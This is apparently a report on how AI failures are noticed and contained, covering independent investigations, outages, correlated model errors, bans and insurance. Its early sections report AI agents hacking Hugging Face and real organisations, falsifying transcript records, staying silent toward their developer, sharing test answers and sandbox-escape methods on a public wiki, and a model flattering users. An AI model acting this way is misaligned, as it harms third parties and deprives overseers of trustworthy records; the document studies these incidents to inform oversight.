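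The example has two limitations. A model that will analyse attack code for a defender may also do it for a criminal, and Hugging Face says it isn't arguing against safeguards on hosted models. Hugging Face is also unusually well equipped to run a large model at short notice, which a hospital probably couldn't do. It advises other organisations to choose and test such a model before they need it.

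### What METR and Redwood could establish

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to examine the agents' behaviour. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own report.

They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and from a copy of the main message board. About 1,200 agents had used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. Many joined because they thought it would help the other agents.

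Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) says that investigators found only a handful of agents that even considered alerting OpenAI, and none that did. One agent reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The volunteer's dilemma doesn't explain this silence, because it assumes that everyone wants somebody to report, and few of these agents seem to have wanted OpenAI to know. About 95% of them were copies of one experimental model, so a disposition in that model could keep hundreds of agents from reporting.

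The investigation had several limits, most of which METR spells out:

- OpenAI set the period, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts date from July 7 or later. The warning signs in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems were out of scope.
- The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. They left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well it had responded.
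- OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR states that, except where the report says so, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.
- METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.
- The investigators couldn't question the experimental model, which OpenAI had locked away, or collect data from OpenAI's systems themselves.

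METR also admits that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. This influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

The evidence was imperfect, partly because agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts. The cases the investigators found were all small and obvious tests, but their search missed some, and more skilful falsification would be harder to find. OpenAI first selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the limitations of that search, OpenAI searched more broadly for agents that had used the message board and found 1,196 transcripts. METR says the additional material led it to revise the report significantly.

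Nobody could read over a thousand transcripts of that length in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. The reader model sometimes adopted the point of view of the agent in the transcript. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and the reader model failed to make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy of the model, asked to review the case, did not correct this and suggested that the first copy might have made the behaviour sound too worrying.

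METR's investigation relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, so it would get zero for independent technology on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, and therefore zero overall. Yet it corrected the public account of the agents' motive and found falsified records that OpenAI's report doesn't acknowledge. That is a reason to use the scale to judge how far to trust an auditor that reports no problems. If METR had found nothing wrong, its dependence on the model would have been a serious objection, but the objection is weaker against a specific finding that people can check against the transcripts.

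### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's announcement of July 21 led Anthropic to look for similar failures of its own. On July 23 it began searching 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. Within a day it had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had broken into the systems of a real organisation during a hacking exercise. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30.

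Outsiders did badly at noticing these incidents. The earliest dated from April, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed anything. One victim was a security company. PyPI, a public software library, came closest to catching an incident independently when its security systems automatically removed a malicious package that Claude had uploaded. By then the package had been available for about an hour, and 15 real systems had installed it.

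An outside partner, Irregular, had also helped to create the problem. It built the tests, and Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the companies, Claude did have access, and neither company noticed until the July search.

In a follow-up, Anthropic said its search had missed a set of transcripts, which it found in August while gathering material for an independent investigation by METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January. METR hadn't yet examined anything, but Anthropic discovered the gap because it had to hand over a complete set of records. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

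Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it had described the incidents mainly as operational failures, because Claude's reasoning repeatedly stated that the internet was a simulation. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss good evidence that their targets were real, and that it had been too ready to take Claude's statements at face value. When Anthropic tested newer monitors that read a model's reasoning, the monitors made the same mistake. They missed the incident involving the package because they accepted the model's claim that nothing real was at stake.

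METR's terms are broader than they were at OpenAI. It has at least eight weeks, transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and access to employees who may share confidential information.

### Messages on a German wiki

In late August, researchers Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former trader, searched the public internet for traces of AI agents. They found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German site for programmers that anyone can edit, Reuters reported. The agents appeared to be OpenAI's. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 names over six weeks. The agents had been sharing test answers and ways around their restrictions.

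OpenAI's spokesperson told Reuters that the wiki activity didn't belong in a report on the Hugging Face incident because the two were unrelated. Leaving it out is defensible as a matter of scope, but it left the public with no account of the activity until outsiders published one. Techzine's *OpenAI agents turned a German wiki into a secret message board* reports that, according to Reuters' sources, OpenAI had known about the activity for weeks. Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May* reports that OpenAI denied another claim, that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

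The wiki edits also raise questions about OpenAI's chronology. OpenAI's August report says an agent used someone else's exposed Hugging Face credential on May 13, and it dates the earliest confirmed file that agents wrote to an outside platform to May 26. According to tbreak, the wiki researchers found attempted edits from May 11 and a successful one on May 24. OpenAI may not count a wiki edit as a file, or may have left the wiki out because it considered it a separate matter. Either way, someone relying only on OpenAI's report would date the first writing outside its systems two days too late.

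Within hours, the report's publication prompted the German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller and other volunteers to search for traces of the agents beyond the wiki, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Five days after the report, Fortune (2026) put the number of additional websites at 12. The researchers needed no access to OpenAI to find these traces, because the agents had written on public pages. But they could prove who ran the agents only through what the agents wrote and what OpenAI chose to confirm.

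Regulators have moved more slowly. Fortune reported on September 7 that, after the wiki report, the New York legislator Alex Bores asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The research exemption in the EU's AI Act could still defeat those investigations. In the United States, Schneier asked in August why nobody was charging OpenAI under the federal law against computer intrusion.

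### Users and the flattering model

Ordinary users have also exposed a failure that took no technical skill to spot. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered people and endorsed almost anything they proposed. Users posted examples online, including a reply congratulating someone for stopping their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

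Here too, some insiders had noticed first. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that a few of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But its release process had no specific test for flattery, its other tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. OpenAI released it, and later called that the wrong decision.

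Users therefore approved of the model in the trial but objected to it soon after its release. In the trial, each person judged the model by their own conversations, and people tend to enjoy praise. After the release, they could also see the praise other people were getting, which looked ridiculous when the idea being praised was terrible. Comparing conversations exposed a fault that individual ratings had missed. OpenAI also thought that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem, so users' approval was partly a cause of the fault as well as a poor test for it.

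The users' main advantage was speed. The withdrawal began three days after the release, while the agents' activity on the wiki took about three months to become public. But the flattery was easy to notice because it was extreme and appeared in the product itself. A model that was only slightly too agreeable might have passed the same trial and pleased users for years.

### Failures that leave no record

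If an AI agent broke into a small company with no monitoring during a test, and the developer never searched the logs, nobody would know about the break-in to report it. The share of known incidents that outsiders noticed can therefore be misleading. Suppose AI agents break into 100 organisations and 25 of the victims notice. If the developers never search their own records, the public hears about at most 25 break-ins, all noticed by outsiders. If the developers do search, and independently find 80 of the 100, the number of known break-ins rises to about 85, and the victims' share falls to 29% even though just as many victims noticed.

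Even a thorough search can miss incidents. Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts found all four of the incidents the company already knew about. That is reassuring, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16, so the result alone doesn't rule out that the scan misses up to about half of them. Its designers also knew what those four incidents looked like, so it may be worse at finding other kinds.

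Sometimes an alert outsider removes the evidence of an incident. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*, a DseWiki moderator had been deleting the agents' pages before the researchers arrived, and the agents had made backup copies to get around the deletions. The moderator was doing the job well, but if the deletions had kept pace with the agents, there might have been little left for anyone to find in August.

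## Outages, bans and changes of supplier

Noticing a failure does little to limit the harm if the failure has already reached everyone, or if the people it affects have nothing else to use. Outages and bans provide evidence on both points.

### One update and 8.5 million crashed computers

The standard example, from outside AI, is the outage of July 19, 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its software. The update called for 21 pieces of data, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20, and looking for the missing one crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's checks had missed this mismatch, which The Hacker News (2024) describes as the most prominent of several shortcomings behind the crash. The company had relied on tests from March, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

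CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then the update had crashed about 8.5 million computers. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, this was under 1% of all Windows machines, but hospitals and airlines were among the customers. Computers that wouldn't start couldn't download the correction, so staff had to repair many by hand. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), about 99% of the usual number of Windows computers were back online by July 29.

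Computers with another operating system or another security product kept working, and so did Windows machines that were switched off during those 78 minutes. A hospital with spare computers was no better off if the spares ran the same software.

One argument for sharing a system is that a single correction fixes it everywhere, as it would for the 200 hospitals with the misread drug name. CrowdStrike issued a correction in little more than an hour, but the failure had already disabled the machines that needed it.

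Releasing the update in stages would have contained the damage better. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 1% of customers first and waited an hour, it would probably have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. AI developers can also release models in stages, but this works best for failures that are immediate and obvious. OpenAI tried its flattering version of GPT-4o on a small group of users first, but the trial didn't stop the release because those users liked the model.

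Help Net Security's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* reports that CrowdStrike hired two outside firms to review its code, but only after the crash.

### Backups that failed together

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents computing power to many other companies. On October 19 and 20, 2025, part of it failed for about 14 and a half hours. The messaging service Signal stopped working, Slack and Zoom had problems, and thousands of websites and apps went down, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?*.

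The cause was a fault in a system with built-in redundancy. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that three independent copies of one program kept an address directory up to date so that other software could find a widely used database. One copy was unusually late in installing an old set of addresses. A second copy installed the newest set and started deleting outdated ones. The late copy then overwrote the new addresses with its old ones, which the second copy deleted as outdated. This left the directory entry empty and in a state that none of the three copies could repair.

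This is an example of Sagan's first warning, that a safeguard can create a new way for everything to fail. Using a single copy would have prevented the collision, but it would have left the system more exposed to ordinary breakdowns.

Engineers restored the database in about three hours, but the backlog caused further failures. Some new servers came into use before their network settings arrived, so automatic health checks flagged working equipment as faulty and removed it from service, which made the outage worse. Engineers had to switch off the automatic removals to bring that equipment back.

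Customers who kept copies of their data in other regions could still reach them, and servers already running stayed up. But some connections between regions were hard to see in advance. For about an hour and a half, some customers of an AWS data-analysis service couldn't run queries anywhere in the world, because the service checked their identity in the region that had failed. AWS's customer support system switched to another region as planned, then locked out legitimate users because one component was sending it wrong information. AWS had prepared for that component to stop responding, but not for it to respond incorrectly. Customers couldn't open support cases for almost three hours.

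On June 9, 2025, a routine daily update disconnected many of OpenAI's servers from the company's network. At the worst point, about 35% of ChatGPT requests and about 25% of requests from other companies' software failed. Full recovery took more than 15 hours, partly because OpenAI had no emergency tool for reconnecting the servers. Companies whose software could send the same requests to another developer's model could keep working.

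That backup fails if both developers depend on the same supplier. On November 18, 2025, an outage at Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for about a fifth of the world's websites, disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude. The outage lasted about five and a half hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025).

On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed at about the same time. In *Global AI Blackout*, Tiwari (2026) counted more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT in the United States. KIberblick's *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* (2026) reports that Claude's outage lasted just under three hours, and that people working with AI coding agents couldn't switch because the obvious alternatives were down too. Anthropic recorded that it had identified the cause within 15 minutes, but none of the three companies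 published a cause.

The AI Downside's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026) attributes the outages to the companies' reliance on a few cloud and delivery networks, but says nobody has established a shared cause. One of the Claude models, Sonnet, kept working. Users switching from the first service to fail may also have overloaded the others.

Overload can turn one failure into several even if the companies share no equipment. Suppose three equally large AI providers each run at 70% of capacity. If one fails and all its users move to the others, the remaining two would need 105% of their capacity. With ten providers, the remaining nine would need only about 78%. OpenAI had a small version of this problem on July 19, 2026, when it lost one copy of a database that identifies users. The remaining capacity in that region couldn't carry the load, and the automatic system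 didn't redirect enough traffic. Engineers started redirecting traffic by hand after 38 minutes, and the service recovered 19 minutes later.

A customer who wants a reliable backup needs to know which companies its suppliers depend on, and whether the backup will have spare capacity when many other customers need it too. AI companies seldom publish enough information for customers to find out.

### People whom every product gets wrong

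When three working products are all wrong about the same person, the failure is much harder to notice than an outage, which everyone can see, and the person can't solve it by switching products.

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, measured how often different commercial systems fail on the same item. They used an existing record of how systems from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Baidu and Megvii had performed on 11 sets of photographs, recordings and reviews. Three systems had judged each item, and they counted the items that all three got wrong.

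The table gives four of the 11 results. The expected figures assume that the three systems failed independently.

| What the systems judged | Errors by the best system | All three wrong, expected | All three wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in photographs of faces | 28.3% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Spoken digits | 21.7% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Tone of Chinese food-delivery reviews | 11.0% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
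| Tone of Yelp reviews | 4.3% | 0.2% | 2.1% |

In about half the cases where the best system was wrong, both of the others were wrong too, so switching to either would not have helped the user.

Gains in accuracy didn't help these users much. Toups and colleagues looked at cases where a system's accuracy had improved by at least half a percentage point in a year. On average, 27% of the mistakes the system could have fixed were also made by both rivals, but only 10% of its improvements were on those items. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's system for judging the delivery reviews fixed 78 mistakes that both rivals shared and made 78 new ones that both rivals also made. A developer that looks only at its system's average accuracy wouldn't notice this.

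Some items were hard, and the systems failed together more often on faces whose emotion people disagreed about. But they also failed together on some faces that people found easy. Difficulty alone would explain the results only if about a quarter of the items were roughly three and a half times as hard as average. Shared training data could explain some of the remaining joint failures, but the companies don't disclose enough to test this.

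A human second opinion may not be more independent than a second AI model's. Toups and colleagues also compared two AI models and two dermatologists on 656 photographs of skin lesions, and the dermatologists' results were more alike than the models'. This counts against the idea that people make more varied mistakes than machines, but the study included only two dermatologists, and they saw only photographs. On the darkest skin, the models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than independent models would have, and on the lightest skin 1.5 points less often. The dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone.

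These systems are old, and the test results are counts of photographs and reviews, not of customers who tried three products in turn. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4.2 million real job applications to 156 employers, all of which screened candidates through one company, pymetrics. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks, and a model trained for each job recommended them or didn't. Applicants could play only once every 330 days, so their applications to different employers in that period relied on the same results.

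The models turned down about 42% of applications. If their decisions were independent, about 3% of people who applied for four jobs would get no recommendations, but 10% got none. Among people who applied for ten jobs, 4% got none. Bommasani and colleagues then examined an earlier experiment that had sent about 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American companies with no screening company in common. In that experiment, the number of people whom every employer rejected was close to what independence predicts.

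The two groups aren't perfectly comparable, because the fictional applicants sought only entry-level jobs, but the difference is still good evidence that using one supplier can link decisions that look separate. The link was only partial. When Bommasani and colleagues had 495 of the models assess 939 people, even the least successful person got recommendations from 52 of them. But applicants would have had to apply for about 25 similar jobs to bring the chance of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models had been independent.

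Kim and colleagues found in a simulated job market that exclusion rose much more when every firm used the same language model than when firms used different models from one developer. A customer that can't change developers may therefore still benefit from choosing a different model. Correlated errors between developers' models limit the added benefit of changing developers too.

Hedden and Raghavan object that shared screening need not leave more people out of work. If there are 90 jobs for 100 candidates, ten people will be unemployed whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in many.

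Their first argument is convincing for jobs but doesn't apply to most AI failures. When a scribe writes the wrong drug for one patient, no other patient gets a better prescription. The second argument depends on someone examining the shared algorithm properly. Researchers at pymetrics had combined the figures for all jobs and found no racial gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under American employment guidelines. Because the data was all in one place, Bommasani and colleagues, outside researchers whose work pymetrics had no power to veto, could check each job separately. They found such gaps against Black applicants in 10.6% of the jobs.

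### Countries and customers that refused

In January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexual images of real women and children. On Friday, January 9, xAI restricted image generation to paying subscribers, Fortune (2026) reported. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day and Malaysia followed that weekend, according to *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (Berry, 2026). *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026) describes them as the first countries to do so.

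The governments acted within days of the public outcry, but users could get around the blocks with a VPN or a small change to their internet settings. eWeek's *Grok AI Still Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* reports that many did, so at least some users stayed with Grok instead of switching to another chatbot. A national block also did not protect a woman in Jakarta from a user abroad who had her photograph.

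The blocks led to promises from the companies behind Grok. Its developer told the Philippines, which had also blocked it, that it would exclude all pornography from the local version, according to Arab News' *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot*. Malaysia restored access after X, the social network that carries Grok, promised extra safeguards. ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) reported on January 26 that all three countries had lifted their blocks, but RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026) dates Indonesia's decision to February 1. Indonesia received a written commitment and kept the option of suspending Grok again.

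The blocks' contribution is hard to judge because xAI also faced other pressure. India had given the company 72 hours to make changes and report on them, British ministers had condemned it, and the European Union opened an investigation in late January. The restriction to subscribers came before either block. Before restoring access, a government could also have repeated the offending requests to check whether Grok had changed, which would have been stronger evidence than a promise.

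School districts have less power over a developer than a national government does. In September 2026, New York City announced a ban on generative AI for elementary and middle school pupils, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). A district can block chatbots on its own devices, but not on a pupil's phone at home. If pupils move from school accounts to personal ones, their teachers will see less of what goes wrong.

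Refusing an AI system is easiest when people can take over its work immediately. In June 2024, Restaurant Business reported that McDonald's would end its test of an IBM system that took orders by voice at more than 100 American drive-throughs. Customers had been posting videos of the system's absurd mistakes. McDonald's was slow to react, as the test had lasted nearly three years, but staff could go back to taking the orders themselves. The company rejected only this system and still expected to use automated voice ordering in future.

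### Refusing the Pentagon

A company that refuses a powerful customer may lose more than the sale. In 2026 the US Department of War (the Pentagon) wanted its AI suppliers to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still ruled out using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". The following dates come from the court's opinion, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

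| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 24 | Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept "all lawful uses" |
| February 26 | Anthropic refused |
| March 3 | Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk |
| March 6 | The department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days at most |

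The government mainly argued that the military need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations, according to *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026). It also argued that Anthropic's continuing influence over its models was itself a security risk. A commander who depends on a model has reason to worry if another organisation can decide what the model does, and hospitals have the same reason to worry about a vendor that can change their AI scribe overnight.

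Anthropic replied that the law didn't allow the government to use a security label in this way. In its October 13 petition, the company argues that the court's reading gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that other American companies could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

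In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the supply-chain designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that using Claude in its systems was a national-security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Because the laws differ, the rulings don't strictly contradict each other, though Anthropic argues that they conflict. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full appeals court will probably rehear the case, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

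The Pentagon was entitled to reject the terms and buy another model, like any customer. The designation went further because it also barred Claude from contractors' work on the department's systems. In the model where an auditor weighs her fee against the risk of exposure, the threat of such a designation gives her another reason not to refuse. A cloud company or an auditor with large government contracts might now hesitate to refuse support for a system that the government wants.

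The case also shows that large customers don't always use their power to demand safer products. This customer wanted fewer restrictions, and the developer refused.

### What refusing costs

Few customers could switch models as quickly as Hugging Face did to GLM 5.2. Even the Pentagon, which had declared Claude a security risk, allowed up to 180 days to remove it. A customer that has built a model into its software has to find a replacement, test it, adapt its instructions and retrain staff, and may still be using the old model in the meantime. If a fault causes most of its harm in the first month, a switch that takes six months will prevent very little of it.

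Losing access to an AI system affects some users more than others. *Beyond Code* (2025) studied software developers in a country that temporarily banned ChatGPT. Novices' productivity fell by 15.2%, while more experienced developers showed no significant change. Novices seemed not to have fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended, though the remaining gap could have been due to chance. A hospital with many junior staff may therefore find it harder to stop using a faulty system than one with many senior staff, and its staff may also be less likely to notice the fault.

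People may also benefit from giving up AI for a while. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment with 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States, in which those who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than a comparison group that gave it up for one day. Most of them had used it mainly for practical tasks rather than company. But all participants had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so the experiment left out the people who would have missed it most. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), office workers who went without language models for four days discovered gaps in how they worked. A similar planned trial would be an inexpensive way for a company to learn how dependent it is on AI before an outage or a scandal forces it to stop using it.

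Customers can also abandon a sound product because of a false report. Suppose a hospital hears that its AI scribe misreads drug names, and gives the report a 30% chance of being true. The fault would cost it $500,000, and changing suppliers would cost $200,000. Staying has an expected cost of $150,000, so leaving immediately would be a mistake. But if a $5,000 test could settle the question, testing first and leaving only if the fault was real would have an expected cost of $65,000. An independent tester can therefore prevent a mistaken boycott as well as justify a sensible one. The hospital should test the replacement too, since it may have the same fault.

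Refusing one function of an AI system is often better than refusing the whole system. The hospital could keep the scribe and have a person enter every rare prescription, which takes minutes and needs no new supplier. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked all of Grok to stop its image generation, probably because they couldn't switch off that function themselves. Refusal would be much easier if contracts let customers turn off one feature or go back to an earlier version.

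A single small customer still has little influence over the developer. If each of the 200 hospitals pays $50,000 a year and fixing the fault would cost $2 million, the developer recovers that cost only if the fix prevents at least 40 hospitals from leaving for a year. Forty hospitals are unlikely to leave together by chance, but they might if an auditor published the fault or if their shared insurer declined to cover it.

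## What insurers' policies and claims show

If the 200 hospitals with the faulty AI scribe share a malpractice insurer, its claims office may be the only place outside the developer that receives reports of all their injuries. Each hospital also needs that insurer to renew its policy. This gives the insurer several chances to make the hospitals safer. In *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, Baker and Swedloff sort liability insurers' activities into seven kinds, from setting prices to funding research and dealing with public regulators.

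### From inspection to renewal

Before selling a policy, the insurer could test the scribe on the national drug register, as an auditor might. It would need access to the product, testers who understand it, and a premium large enough to pay them. Industry insiders told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. A small clinic gets a standard policy and little individual advice.

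The insurer can also write conditions into the policy, such as requiring a person to confirm every rare prescription. Cyber insurers have required multi-factor authentication, which makes users prove their identity in more than one way when they log in. A condition helps only if it addresses the cause of the losses and somebody checks months later that the staff still follow it.

An insurer can offer a lower premium for safety work and let the client decide whether to do it. Suppose that confirming rare prescriptions by hand cuts a hospital's yearly chance of a $1 million claim from 2% to 1%. This saves the insurer $10,000 a year on average, so it can take up to $10,000 off the premium. If the extra work costs the hospital $15,000 a year, the discount is too small to change its decision. The insurer also has to know which hospitals do the work, or careless ones will get the discount too.

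Claims data comes later, and it is useful only if there are enough claims to show a pattern and claims staff record that AI was involved. The claims must also arrive early enough for somebody to learn from them. Workers breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s, for example, but the most expensive lawsuits came decades later, when some of the companies responsible no longer existed.

Finally, the insurer can refuse to renew. This threat doesn't work if a competitor will insure the same hospital without asking questions. Competition can also discourage the earlier steps, because an insurer that pays to make a client safer may lose that client to a rival that can charge less now that the risk is lower.

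Even an insurer that does all this well aims to reduce claims, which is not quite the same as reducing harm. According to Trout, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers help clients limit their liability by hiring lawyers who bury damaging information. This makes failures harder for other outsiders to discover.

### Ten thousand policies and one model

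Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies to businesses that use AI, and each business has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of losing $1 million. The insurer expects ten losses a year, costing $10 million in total. If the losses are independent, the number of losses per year has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 3.2, so the total cost typically varies by about $3 million.

Now suppose that all 10,000 businesses use the same model and lose money only when it fails, which has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year. The average cost is still $10 million.

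| | Independent losses | One model causes every loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly cost | $10 million | $10 million |
| Standard deviation | $3.2 million | $316 million |
| Chance of a year without claims | About 1 in 22,000 | 999 in 1,000 |
| Cost in a 1-in-1,000 bad year | About $21 million | $10 billion |

The insurer can keep $21 million available and almost never run out if losses are independent. But if its policyholders all rely on the same model, it needs $10 billion to cover a single year that will probably not come in anyone's lifetime, and selling more policies of the same kind increases the losses in that year.

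Real losses fall between these extremes, but even a slight correlation matters when there are so many policies. The formula for the effective number of checkers also applies to insurance policies. With a correlation of 0.01 between any two policies, the 10,000 policies spread risk no better than 99 independent ones. The yearly cost then varies ten times as much as it would without correlation.

The insurer also learns much less from experience when its policyholders share one model. If losses are independent, it receives about ten claims a year and can estimate the risk fairly well after five years. With one shared model, it has a 99% chance of seeing no claims in ten years. If the model were ten times as likely to fail, that chance would still be 90%, but claims would average $100 million a year instead of $10 million.

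John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said in October that there had been "very limited claim activity to date", as Saini (2026) reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. He also said that Marsh wanted to understand better how AI risks accumulate. The low number of claims is reassuring about ordinary mistakes by individual users, but it is weak evidence about the risk of a rare fault in a model that everyone uses.

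Kevin Kalinich of Aon, another large broker, said that insurers could absorb one loss of $400 million, but not a mistake by an AI provider that led to 1,000 or 10,000 claims at once, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. An insurer can cap its loss on a single client in that client's policy, but this doesn't cap its total loss when a shared failure triggers thousands of policies at once. The total also depends on the size of the claims, since 10,000 claims of $40,000 each would also come to $400 million.

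In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They consider the failure of a widely shared model the clearest example of a problem new to insurers. Most of the others resemble problems insurers have dealt with before.

Insurers have survived failures in ordinary software that hit many customers at once. Trout cites estimates that the CrowdStrike outage cost them between $400 million and $1.5 billion, and early reports that premiums didn't rise much afterwards. But cyber insurers cap or exclude many kinds of catastrophic loss. Some also exclude events in which one AI failure affects many customers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*. Such a policy would cover a hospital if its own staff set up the scribe badly, but perhaps not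 if the scribe misread the same drug at every hospital using it.

### Filings and exclusions in force

Many businesses are insured against AI losses without having asked for it, because their older policies neither mention nor exclude AI. Lawyers call this "silent AI". Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* cites an estimate from *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may come from conventional policies not designed for them.

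Silent cover can be expensive for insurers. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Insurers then excluded terrorism or raised prices so steeply that Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid over 275 times as much as before for each dollar of cover.

Insurers are trying to act on AI before a disaster happens. In January 2026 Verisk, whose ISO unit drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) arising from generative AI. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies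 to injuries and damage from a company's products and completed work.

An optional exclusion has no effect until an insurer adds it to customers' policies, usually at renewal. The insurer generally has to file the wording with state regulators first. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley were among the first to seek permission for AI exclusions. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurance groups had filed by the summer of 2026. CSIS also cites an April report that state commissioners had approved over 80% of the requests. But AIG said it had no current plans to use its exclusion.

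The filings therefore show that many insurers want the option to stop covering AI, but not how many customers have lost cover. CSIS says that no institution has a national picture, because each state's commissioner sees only that state's filings. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Jergler that insurers would probably go on to adopt the exclusions they had filed. Counting exclusions could also understate how much insurers are reducing cover, since the law firm Fenwick warns that they are narrowing definitions in their basic policies too.

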